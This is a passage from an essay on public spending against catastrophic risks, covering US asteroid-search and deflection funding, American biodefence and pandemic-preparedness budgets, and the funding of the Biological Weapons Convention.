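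The scientific case for searching was the same in 2010 as in 2005, so Dreier looked for political causes. In 2009 a White House review had found NASA's plan to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested an asteroid as an interim destination for astronauts. The next budget request, for FY2011, proposed quintupling the money for asteroid searches. The stated reasons were a new National Research Council report on the impact hazard and the prospect of finding places for astronauts to visit. NASA received only $7.8 million for the searches that year and got the full increase in FY2012. The doubling in FY2014 supported the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a plan to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, which required NASA to find a suitable asteroid first. NASA later dropped the mission, but the search kept its funding.

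DART, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, was a spacecraft built to crash into an asteroid and change its path. Congress began paying for it in FY2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. The Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which led DART, had no other planetary mission to follow the solar probe it was finishing. Dreier thinks this is the likely reason for Congress's sudden interest.

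The White House had already settled its budget request before the Chelyabinsk meteor, the obvious alternative explanation for the increase in search funding. The meteor exploded over the Russian city in February 2013 and injured more than a thousand people, and the search budget doubled the following year. Dreier grants that the event "certainly didn't hurt".

The budget rose in jumps, as the claim about visible events requires, but mostly not after such events. Frightening events led to studies and mandates, but only the small search of 1998 received money in response to one. The large increases came when asteroid work helped with something else that NASA or a member of Congress already wanted. Muehlhauser's case for hope fairly listed asteroids among the dangers that elites had handled effectively, but a danger that doesn't fit an agency's other plans may have to wait much longer.

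### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out the points of light that move. Astronomers calculate each object's orbit from measurements over days or weeks, then project it forward to see whether it meets the Earth, which it hardly ever does. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* reports that almost 2,000 known asteroids have some chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years, but most are very small and their chances are typically far below 1 per cent.

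Every asteroid that astronomers find and rule out as a threat leaves one fewer that might hit Earth without warning. If they have ruled out 95 per cent of a size class, about 5 per cent of the original risk remains. Most of this reduction is better knowledge, because the search does not change any asteroid's path. But if an asteroid is on a collision course, finding it early gives people decades to deflect it.

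Telescopes on the ground have trouble finding dark asteroids because they detect reflected sunlight. If two asteroids have the same diameter but one reflects 25 per cent of sunlight and the other 5 per cent, the first looks five times as bright. Asteroids give off the light they absorb as heat, so in the infrared the darker one, which absorbs 95 per cent rather than 75 per cent, is slightly brighter. An infrared telescope therefore finds dark asteroids about as easily as pale ones and gives a better estimate of their size. JPL's *NASA's Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) explains that a telescope in space can also look closer to the Sun, where glare hides asteroids from the ground.

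NEO Surveyor is NASA's planned space telescope for finding near-Earth asteroids and comets. Its scientists first entered it in the agency's competition for planetary science missions, where it lost to projects that promised more science. It went ahead only once planetary defence had its own budget line. Even then, NASA proposed cutting its funding in the FY2023 budget request, which campaigners at the National Space Society compared to saving on smoke-detector batteries to help pay for a new car. In June 2022 the agency also took back $33 million of the $143 million that Congress had appropriated for FY2022, according to a SpaceNews report reproduced in *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*. A launch had been possible as early as 2026, but NASA now aims for September 2027 and has committed to launching by June 2028, at a total cost of $1.2 billion.

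The telescope should find two-thirds of the asteroids over 140 metres in five years, so it will not meet the 2005 goal quickly or alone. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile will help. In 2025 the director of the Minor Planet Center, which collects asteroid observations from around the world, told Congress that the two together would supply ten times as much data as all other current sources.

### A telescope paid for by donors

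The B612 Foundation, a charity set up by scientists and former astronauts in 2002, announced in June 2012 that it would build an infrared telescope called Sentinel to find 90 per cent of the asteroids over 140 metres. The telescope would orbit the Sun at about the distance of Venus and point away from the Sun. B612 expected it to cost $450 million and hoped to raise all the money from donors. NASA agreed to help with communications and tracking but provided no funding.

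The B612 Foundation needed $30 million to $40 million a year and raised a small fraction of that. In 2015 NASA ended its agreement with the foundation because B612 had missed its milestones, and the foundation later gave up the project. Donors had much the same reason to hold back as governments do, since a telescope that protects everyone protects people who gave nothing. Unlike a treasury, donors also had to rely on each other to complete the telescope, so a gift of $10 million would achieve something only if others gave the remaining $440 million.

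Sentinel may also have caused some crowding out, in which private spending replaces money that a government would have spent, or the reverse. NASA had less reason to build a telescope while a private one seemed to be on the way, and donors had less reason to give to Sentinel if they expected NASA to build one. But donors never gave enough to replace a public programme, so any such effect came from the promise of a telescope.

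B612 then turned to software. Its researchers wrote a program that links faint points of light in old telescope images taken on different nights, and in 2022 they announced it had found more than 100 new asteroids. This kind of work costs far less than a spacecraft, and B612 can get results from it without waiting for other donors.

### What DART measured

On 26 September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at about 14,000 miles an hour. Dimorphos is an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA chose a pair because a small change in speed would be easy to measure. Telescopes on Earth could time the orbit by watching the pair dim as one asteroid passed in front of the other. Before the impact, Dimorphos orbited Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes. The impact shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, when NASA had required only 73 seconds for the mission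 to count as a success.

The crash slowed Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second, roughly 3.6 times as much as the spacecraft's momentum alone would have. The rest of the slowing came from rock that flew backwards off the surface and pushed the asteroid the other way. Nobody could confidently predict the size of this effect beforehand because it depends on what the asteroid is made of.

A change in speed of 2.7 millimetres a second would by itself move an asteroid about 850 kilometres in ten years. It also changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, so the shift builds up with each orbit and comes to about three times as much, or 2,500 kilometres. The Earth's radius is 6,400 kilometres, so one DART could turn an asteroid like Dimorphos from a direct hit into a near miss only if it struck about 25 years ahead. With less warning, it would take several spacecraft. An asteroid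 a kilometre wide has about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so deflecting it would take something far more powerful, probably a nuclear explosive.

Dreier estimates that DART cost about $314 million, though roughly half of that was still projected spending when he wrote. The mission showed that its deflection method works, but no country keeps a deflection spacecraft ready to launch.

### The 2024 YR4 alert and free riding

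A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to wreck a city. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025, then fell almost to zero within days.

Such a rise and fall is normal. Early measurements place the asteroid somewhere along a long strip of space on the date of the possible impact, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth takes up. As new measurements shorten the strip, that share grows and the chance rises, until the strip no longer includes the Earth and the chance drops to about zero.

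Once the chance of impact passed 1 per cent, NASA had to notify other American agencies and two international groups: a network of astronomers who make follow-up observations, and a group of space agencies that plans the response to an impact threat. This was the first use of the procedure, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Some of the officials NASA briefed had just joined the new administration, and staff had to explain the situation to them.

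The alert shows that countries cooperate well when little is required of them, because an astronomer who shares a measurement gives up almost nothing. Funding for telescopes and spacecraft is a better test of free riding. NASA-funded surveys make more than nine in ten discoveries of near-Earth asteroids, so most of the world does get its warnings at American expense.

Other countries have paid for missions, though. ESA spent about €360 million on Hera, which launched in October 2024 to examine Dimorphos after the DART impact. In November 2025 its member states approved RAMSES, a spacecraft that will accompany the asteroid Apophis as it passes Earth in April 2029, closer than geostationary satellites. Japan is contributing to RAMSES, and its DESTINY+ probe may fly past Apophis as well. China has announced a deflection test similar to DART, to be launched around 2027.

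These sums are substantial, and they rule out the strongest version of the free-riding argument, in which every other government waits for the United States to act. But a space mission also brings scientific results, contracts for national industries and prestige, and most of these benefits go to the country that funds it. A catalogue of asteroid orbits brings much smaller benefits of this kind, and other governments have largely left that work to the United States.

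### Two years of proposed cuts

In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget for FY2026 by 24 per cent and its science funding by 47 per cent. The Planetary Society organised a campaign in which supporters sent nearly 85,000 messages to Congress and more than 300 people lobbied in person. In January 2026 Congress rejected almost all of the cuts. In *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), the society's head of government relations credits the campaign, though the society depends on members' donations and so has an interest in saying this.

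The campaign was less about asteroids than its size suggests. The White House requested $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, which it had never proposed to cancel, and Congress provided $300 million. The White House did want to end OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft already on its way to Apophis, but Congress kept it going with $20 million. The campaign therefore won at most about $54 million for asteroid work. The alert over 2024 YR4, less than a year before the vote, may also have helped.

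The White House again proposed cutting NASA's science budget for FY2027, by 46 per cent. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier 2026) reports that The Planetary Society counted 53 missions that would probably end, but that the request again funded NEO Surveyor, which was close to launch. The society started a new campaign with more than 20 partner organisations. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and another $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The committee's bill would still cut NASA's science budget to $6 billion. On 12 November, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith 2026) reported that a Senate draft would raise the science budget to $7.43 billion. The draft fully funds the key missions in development, according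 to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*. Neither bill is law. A stopgap keeps NASA near its FY2026 level until 11 December, and congressional negotiators expect to need another.

A proposed cut can do harm even if Congress rejects it. According to *House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA's FY2027 Budget Request*, NASA head Jared Isaacman told a House committee that the agency usually sets its priorities by the lowest of the three budget figures from the House, the Senate and the White House.

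Still, the asteroid budget meets the test of persistence. It grew more than fivefold after inflation between FY2014 and FY2024, even though the party in the White House changed twice and there was no other impact like Chelyabinsk. NASA planned to cut the budget from $346.3 million in FY2027 to $81.0 million in FY2028, entirely because the telescope's budget would drop from $305.5 million to $37.1 million once it was built. NASA planned to increase the rest of the budget slightly, from $40.8 million to $44.0 million, so the overall cut does not show the predicted fading of interest.

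The plan lacks a successor mission. A 2022 review of priorities in planetary science recommended a mission to practise reaching a small asteroid at short notice, but the budget up to FY2030 has no separate item for one. Two small spacecraft that scientists want to send to Apophis are in storage, and NASA says their use depends on future budgets. Funding for everything except the telescope is $41.0 million in FY2030, the same as in FY2024, so with inflation at 3 per cent it would buy about a sixth less. If Congress starts no new mission by then, the claim that funding fades will look stronger than it does now.

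### Spending compared with the risk

Ord estimates in his book that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. Given what the surveys have found, he puts the chance for the next hundred years at about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids over ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, the chance falls from about 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million.

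Shulman and Thornley's method converts these chances into dollar values. Parson's example, an asteroid two kilometres across, would kill 1.5 billion people, about a quarter of humanity when he wrote. If it killed a quarter of Americans, the loss at $7 million a life would be about $580 trillion. Before the surveys, when the estimated chance was 1 in 600,000 a year, eliminating the risk would have been worth nearly $1 billion a year to the United States alone. Eliminating the risk that remains after the surveys is worth about $50 million a year. Both figures are too high, since most asteroids in this class are barely over a kilometre across and would kill fewer people, but the ratio between them is still accurate.

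The search that brought about most of this change cost around $50 million over twelve years. Because so little money dealt with so large a risk, the search supports Parson's objection to comparing total spending with total loss. But it was still too slow. In 1998 four-fifths of the large asteroids had not been found, and each year of delay left Americans with an unexamined risk worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while NASA saved perhaps $10 million a year by going slowly. At that time the claim about the level of spending was right by a wide margin. Free riding doesn't explain the delay, because the United States would have gained from a faster search even if no other country paid anything.

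The claim that governments spend far too little on the asteroid risk no longer holds. If NEO Surveyor found all the remaining large asteroids, the benefit would be $50 million a year, worth about $700 million today at a discount rate of 7 per cent or $1.7 billion at 3 per cent. The telescope costs $1.2 billion, and it will also find thousands of smaller asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. Posner's cruder test gives a similar answer. In 2004 it implied that spending was too low by a factor of about three thousand. Since then spending has grown about 75-fold and the risk from large asteroids has fallen about twentyfold, so the remaining shortfall is about a factor of two.

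The pessimists were most wrong about how governments would divide spending between global and regional threats. Congress began with the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe and turned to smaller ones later, partly because large asteroids are brighter and easier to find. Most of the money now goes to looking for regional threats, which is sensible because little of the global threat from asteroids remains. Comets from the outer solar system are still a gap, since no survey can catalogue them in advance and they might give a year or so of warning. The international groups fit the pessimists' prediction better, because they have no telescopes or spacecraft of their own and rely on what national agencies choose to provide. The success also did not spread to other natural hazards. No government has a volcano programme on this scale, for example, although Ord rates supervolcanoes the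 greater danger.

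## American biodefence and pandemic preparedness

Biodefence was already a multibillion-dollar government programme when writers on catastrophic risk began calling it neglected. In the United States, the funding followed a small attack in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores reached several news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Civilian biodefence received well under $1 billion in FY2001. From FY2002 the government spent a steady $5 billion to $7 billion a year on civilian and military biodefence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request*. The figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, and exclude Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines that received another $3.3 billion in FY2004 and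 FY2005.

### How BioShield makes a market

A company that develops an anthrax drug may never sell a dose, because hardly anyone needs one unless there is an attack. Suppose the drug costs $300 million to develop and one attempt in three succeeds. Ignoring manufacturing costs, a successful drug has to bring in $900 million for the company to break even. If there is a 2 per cent chance of an attack while the drug is on the market, and the government would then buy $2 billion worth, expected sales are only $40 million. BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, offers a guaranteed purchase. If the government promises to buy $1 billion worth of a drug that works, whether or not there is an attack, the project becomes worthwhile.

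Companies could believe the promise because Congress set aside about $5.6 billion in advance for ten years, but they were paid only when they delivered. VaxGen, a small Californian company, won an $877.5 million contract in 2004 for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. It had to finance the development itself, fell behind schedule and lost the contract in December 2006. That same month Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays for part of late-stage development. If BARDA covers $200 million of the $300 million in the example, a successful drug has to bring in only $300 million.

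Several budgets now fund a product at different stages. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund the early research and BARDA the later trials. BioShield pays for the last steps before approval and for the first purchases, and the Strategic National Stockpile then stores the product and replaces it when it expires. All but NIH belong to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). BioShield has invested in 39 products since 2007, and 27 have reached the stockpile or reserves that manufacturers hold for the government, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). One purchase was $37 million worth of cefiderocol, an antibiotic for resistant infections, according to *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats* by CIDRAP, an infectious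 disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The system is weakest at its last stage, when the stockpile takes over products from BioShield. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) reports that the stockpile has taken over two products and may take over eleven more by FY2029, but that its budget has not kept pace. If the stockpile can't afford a drug that has no other customers, the manufacturer has little reason to keep making it, and the government may lose what it spent on development. BioShield's ten-year fund has also run out, so Congress has to renew the purchase guarantee every year.

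### Threats on the list and off it

BioShield buys products against dangers that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared material threats. The department has declared 17, and several are unrelated to disease. The fund pays for smallpox vaccine, anthrax tests and Ebola treatments, but also for drugs against nerve agents, radiation sickness and burns from a nuclear explosion.

Anthrax, which prompted the whole programme, does not spread from person to person. An attack on a city could kill a great many people, but no anthrax attack could plausibly kill 5 billion. Smallpox could spread around the world. Ebola and related viruses spread less easily than smallpox, mainly through bodily fluids.

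The list leaves out most natural pandemics. Pandemic influenza has its own budget line, about $308 million in FY2026. BARDA has relied heavily on emergency money for other new diseases, including those caused by coronaviruses, so work on them tended to start after an outbreak and slow when the money ran out. The list can cover an engineered pathogen if it resembles a known one, such as a drug-resistant strain of anthrax, but it can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet.

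The contents of the stockpile reflected these priorities. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had accounted for nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for much of the 2010s. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million of the stockpile's N95 respirators, which are masks that filter out airborne particles. It never replaced most of them, and the stockpile held only about 12 million when COVID-19 arrived. Masks work against any airborne pathogen, so they would have been useful in either a natural or an engineered pandemic.

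### Emergency money and the regular budget

Each outbreak led to a burst of emergency funding. In November 2005 President Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for H5N1 bird flu, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two instalments. Congress provided up to $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in December 2014, after doctors had diagnosed four cases in the United States. President Obama asked for $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016 and got $1.1 billion seven months later, when the virus was already spreading in Florida.

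The bird flu money is the best evidence here for Muehlhauser's case for hope, which requires governments to respond to warnings before a disaster. Congress voted the funds before any American had caught H5N1. But legislators were still responding to deaths, since the virus had killed dozens of people in Asia and Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the government over its disaster preparations.

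COVID-19 was a much larger emergency than the earlier ones. In 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, committed more than $10 billion, about twenty times BARDA's regular annual budget. It ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, much as BioShield does.

The regular budget changed much less. The table shows the main annual budget lines in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. From FY2023 onwards, the figures for BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile come from ASPR. The FY2027 request moves some salaries to another line, but the table includes them in their original lines.

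| Fiscal year | BARDA | BioShield | Stockpile | Hospital preparedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 562 | 735 | 610 | 265 | 2,172 |
| 2022 | 745 | 780 | 845 | 296 | 2,666 |
| 2023 | 950 | 820 | 965 | 305 | 3,040 |
| 2024 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 305 | 3,125 |
| 2025 | 1,015 | 825 | 980 | 305 | 3,125 |
| 2026 | 1,050 | 850 | 1,000 | 307 | 3,207 |
| 2027 (request) | 760 | 725 | 1,000 | 30 | 2,515 |

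Between FY2019 and FY2024 these budget lines grew by 44 per cent, or about 17 per cent after inflation. Since FY2024 the total has grown slightly more slowly than prices.

### What happened to the $88.2 billion

In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness. One goal was to have a vaccine designed, tested and authorised within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The president's science adviser, Eric Lander, compared the effort to the Apollo programme and wanted $15 billion to $20 billion to start it. The money was supposed to come from the Build Back Better bill, but legislators reduced and finally dropped its pandemic funding.

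President Biden made a larger request in March 2022, for the $88.2 billion that Shulman and Thornley later used in their cost-benefit test. The money would cover five years, with $81.7 billion going to HHS, according to OMB (2023), the White House budget office. The biggest item was $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, drugs and tests (The White House, *The Biden Administration's historic investment in pandemic preparedness and biodefense*, 2022). Another $28 billion was for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), $12.1 billion for NIH and $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. The remaining $6.5 billion was for the State Department and the foreign aid agency, USAID.

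The White House asked for $88.2 billion in mandatory funding, which does not need a yearly vote by the appropriations committees. This would have let companies and laboratories plan for five years, and pandemic preparedness would not have had to compete with cancer research for a share of the annual health budget. But mandatory funding required a new law, which Congress never passed, and it provided none of the money.

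For FY2023, Congress raised regular funding for BARDA by $205 million, BioShield by $40 million and the stockpile by $120 million. The total increase of $365 million was about 2 per cent of one year's share of the request. The same bill ordered the creation of a White House office for pandemic preparedness and changed several rules, which cost little.

The request failed partly because of a fight over COVID-19 funding. Also in March 2022, the White House asked for $22.5 billion for vaccines, treatments and tests that it needed immediately. Republicans wanted an account of the trillions that Congress had already approved, and insisted on paying for new measures with unspent money. Negotiators settled on $15.6 billion, but House Democrats objected to taking part of it from funds promised to their states. A $10 billion deal then stalled in the Senate over border policy. Because Congress couldn't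 agree on this money, it was unlikely to approve nearly six times as much to prepare for future pandemics.

Biden asked for $20 billion in each of the next two budgets and again got nothing. In 2023 Congress took back roughly $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit. By then the disease had killed more than a million Americans, so these decisions suggest that even a visible disaster is not enough to make a government prepare properly for the next one.

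### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

For FY2026 the Trump administration requested $2.83 billion for ASPR, 22 per cent less than the year before, and wanted to merge it into the CDC, according to NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials. Congress rejected the cut and provided $3.69 billion, more than either the House or the Senate had proposed in its own bill.

But Congress had less control over what HHS did with the money. In May 2025 the department cancelled $766 million in awards to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine based on messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In August it said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA, worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that such vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways and that other methods were safer. HHS had already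 started a $500 million programme for vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses.

Moving $500 million from mRNA to whole-virus vaccines leaves total vaccine spending unchanged, but probably lowers the country's protection against a fast-spreading, unfamiliar disease. To design an mRNA vaccine, a manufacturer needs only the pathogen's genetic sequence, and it can use much the same equipment for each new vaccine. Moderna shipped its first COVID-19 doses for testing about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the sequence. Making a whole-virus vaccine requires growing large amounts of the virus, which takes longer and may be dangerous if the virus is.

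HHS also planned to shrink its workforce from 82,000 to 62,000 in 2025, through layoffs and departures. Congress still funded ASPR for 950 staff in FY2026, the same number as the year before. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense* reports an agreement that would move money Congress had appropriated for biomedical research to military biodefence programmes. The transfer would raise the biodefence total without increasing the federal budget.

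Some measures against engineered pathogens cost almost nothing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, until the White House had written new rules. The order gave officials 120 days to write them and 90 days to revise the guidelines on how companies that make DNA to order should screen for customers ordering parts of a dangerous virus. Officials missed both deadlines, and NIH suspended dozens of projects in the meantime. Supporters of the order think that such research could cause a pandemic, while many virologists think it helps to prevent one. If the supporters are right, the order could have lowered the risk by more than a large spending programme would, but that reduction would not appear in any budget table.

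Concern about AI-enabled biological threats has also led to rules more than money. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for institutions with federal research funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers. In ASPR's budget request for FY2027, AI appears as a tool for drug discovery, but there is no budget line for AI-enabled threats. Britain, by comparison, has funded an AI biosecurity laboratory.

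For FY2027 the White House proposed $3.34 billion for ASPR, a cut of $356 million. BARDA would lose 28 per cent of its budget, and the grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies would end. The largest increase, $325 million, would pay for a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines. The reserve could help in a pandemic, but its main purpose is to protect against interruptions in foreign supplies.

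The House bill would give ASPR $3.6 billion, $44 million less than in FY2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The House Appropriations Committee says the bill adds $105 million for drugs, vaccines and other medical products, while R&D World reports that it cuts hospital preparedness by $237 million. The CDC would lose $1 billion, though its programmes for readiness and new threats would gain $184 million.

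The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own health bill on 16 November, but neither it nor the House bill is law. The Senate bill would provide about $210 billion in base funding for health, labour and education combined, compared with $201.8 billion in the House bill, so the Senate has more room to avoid cutting these programmes.

### What counts as catastrophic biosecurity spending

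No single agency owns biodefence, as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) complains, so every total depends on somebody's decision about what to include. HHS had 59 per cent of the biodefence funding that OMB counted for FY2023, and the Defense Department 15 per cent. Even within HHS, the result changes enormously with the definition:

| What is counted | Amount | Period |
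|---|---|---|
| Research, regulation, purchase and use of emergency drugs, vaccines and tests | $6.7 billion | FY2025 |
| BARDA, BioShield, stockpile and pandemic influenza | $3.2 billion | FY2026 |
| BARDA's advanced research | $1.05 billion | FY2026 |
| Prize for antivirals that work on several related viruses | up to $150 million | several years from 2026 |
| "Disease X" line within BARDA | $10 million | FY2026 |

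Disease X is the World Health Organization's name for a future epidemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The Disease X budget line is the closest of these to Ord's category of engineered pandemics, and the FY2027 request would eliminate it. But $10 million is too low an estimate of the spending that helps against such pandemics, because BARDA also funds vaccine methods that researchers can adapt to a new disease and a test that reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for one suspected pathogen.

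Most of the $6.7 billion does not go to the worst cases. ASPR wants 65 per cent of a much larger budget for emerging diseases and tools that work against many threats. If HHS already divided its money this way, that work would get about $4.4 billion a year. The actual figure is probably much lower, because pandemic influenza is the largest item ASPR wants funded and BARDA had only $308 million for it in FY2025.

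Work on emerging diseases is also mostly about natural outbreaks. A natural virus usually has relatives that scientists have studied. A pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible might spread before symptoms appear, resist existing drugs and be released in several cities on the same day. The most useful preparations for such an attack don't depend on recognising the pathogen, such as masks, clean indoor air and broad genetic monitoring. The antiviral prize is a partial step in this direction. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a search for drugs that each treat several viruses in one family, but the two families chosen include dengue, Zika and chikungunya, which cause serious mosquito-borne diseases but are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe.

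The priorities were similar twenty years ago. Of more than $36 billion in federal biodefence spending from 2001 to 2007, only 2 per cent, or roughly $100 million a year, went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, according to FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. Almost all the rest went to research or to preparing for an attack that prevention had failed to stop.

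One objection to the neglectedness argument is that biodefence received billions of dollars a year before most philanthropists had heard of it. Advocates can make any field seem neglected by defining it narrowly enough. On the usual formula, a donation looks 670 times better if the field is the $10 million budget line for Disease X than if it is all $6.7 billion of biodefence funding.

A fair count could leave out spending that would do little in an engineered pandemic, such as spending on anthrax vaccine and burn treatments. But much general spending would help. NIH's years of research on vaccines for other coronaviruses supplied the design of the protein in the leading American COVID-19 vaccines. BARDA's staff knew how to place large orders with drug companies because they had been doing it since 2006. If all this spending is counted in proportion to how much it would help, the field probably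 received between several hundred million dollars and a few billion a year. I would not call that neglected in the way AI safety was when the whole world spent tens of millions on it.

The objection is much weaker against the case for filling particular gaps. The stockpile ran short of masks while the government was buying anthrax vaccine for it, and donors who pointed out the shortage before 2020 would not have duplicated the government's work.

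### The record against the four claims

The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $30 billion a year. If all $6.7 billion of HHS spending counts towards that, the government provides a bit more than a fifth, well short of the half that would refute the claim of underfunding. This count is generous, because Biden's $88.2 billion was meant to come on top of existing programmes. If only spending beyond those programmes counts, Congress provided about 2 per cent of the annual sum.

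CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the agencies estimate they need $53.5 billion to meet their requirements for FY2027 to FY2029, but would get $20 billion if funding stays flat. Their estimate comes to $17.8 billion a year, almost exactly the annual cost of Biden's plan. The agencies didn't weigh other uses of the money, and they would be the ones to spend it, so their estimate doesn't show that the benefits would justify the cost. Still, the two figures make it hard to argue that the present budget is about right. The shortfall is real but far smaller than the one for asteroids under Posner's test.

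The prediction that spending follows visible events fits the record very well. Anthrax, bird flu, swine flu, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19 each brought a jump in funding. The optimists were wrong about the kind of spending that follows. Congress quickly funds the response to a danger that is already here, but even COVID-19, the largest of these disasters, did not persuade it to fund a long programme against the next one. A later section discusses why voters reward relief more than preparation.

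The claim about how spending is divided also largely holds. Most of the money has gone to known agents and ordinary outbreaks, and very little to prevention. But ASPR now gives priority to methods that work against many threats, so it is not preparing only for a repeat of the last attack. A new health secretary can easily undo part of this shift, as happened with the mRNA cancellations.

The pessimists were most wrong about whether funding would last. Biodefence spending stayed at $5 billion to $7 billion a year for most of a decade after the anthrax letters, though there was no other such attack. The budget lines that grew after COVID-19 kept most of their gains through FY2026, despite the change of president in 2025. Grants for local readiness held up less well. Federal support for state health departments' emergency work fell from about $940 million a year in the early 2000s to $735 million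 in FY2024, a loss of more than half after inflation. Federal funding for hospital preparedness has lost about two-thirds of its value since 2004. Drug and vaccine manufacturers want further contracts, while hospitals have many more urgent requests to make of Congress than money for epidemic training.

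## The Biological Weapons Convention and other international bodies

If the public-goods argument is right, we should expect governments to underfund the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) especially badly, because each country gets only a small part of the benefit. Writers on existential risk often cite the tiny budget of the treaty, which came into force in 1975. In *The Precipice*, Ord put it at $1.4 million a year, less than the budget of an average McDonald's restaurant.

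### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans its 189 member states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It allows work for protective or peaceful purposes, such as growing anthrax to test a vaccine. Whether a laboratory breaks the treaty therefore depends on how much it grows and why, which outsiders can rarely see.

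A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can block the request. Since 1987 members have also been supposed to send yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but no international body checks whether the reports are true. The most members had submitted in a year, as of September 2025, was 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

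The Soviet Union helped draft the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. After the programme came to light, the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and admit inspectors from a new organisation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that inspectors would probably miss a determined cheat, and that visits would risk exposing biodefence and trade secrets. Other governments also had reservations, but the American refusal ended the talks.

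The anthrax letters were sent in autumn 2001, yet that December the American delegation tried to end the negotiators' mandate altogether. The attacks led to more national funding for biodefense but did not increase the international budget. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, verification stayed off the convention's agenda for 20 years.

### What four people cost

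The convention's only dedicated staff work in its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. Members created the unit in 2006 with three people and allowed it a fourth in 2022. It organises meetings, collects the yearly reports, encourages the remaining countries to join and keeps a database of offers and requests for help. The unit closes unless each Review Conference, held about every five years, renews it. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), one of a series of eyewitness reports on the convention's meetings, says the convention is the only treaty banning a whole category of weapons of mass destruction without a permanent institution.

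The UN's regular budget contributes nothing to the convention, according to *Financial Matters*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Members share the cost using the UN scale of assessments, adjusted because the convention and the UN have different members. The scale depends mainly on national income, with a minimum share of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent, which the United States pays.

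The United Nations' *Estimated costs of the intersessional programme of the Convention* (2011) put the total at $1.94 million a year for 2012 to 2015, with $1.33 million for a unit of five people and the rest for ten days of meetings. Members kept the unit at three people, which reduces the total to about $1.45 million at the same prices, close to Ord's figure. The table extends the calculation to 2026 using American inflation, so its last row is a rough estimate rather than an official budget.

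| Period | Staff | Meeting days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015, as the UN estimated it | 5 | 10 | $1.94 million |
| 2012–2015, with the staff members allowed | 3 | 10 | about $1.45 million |
| 2026 | 4 | 18 | about $3 million |

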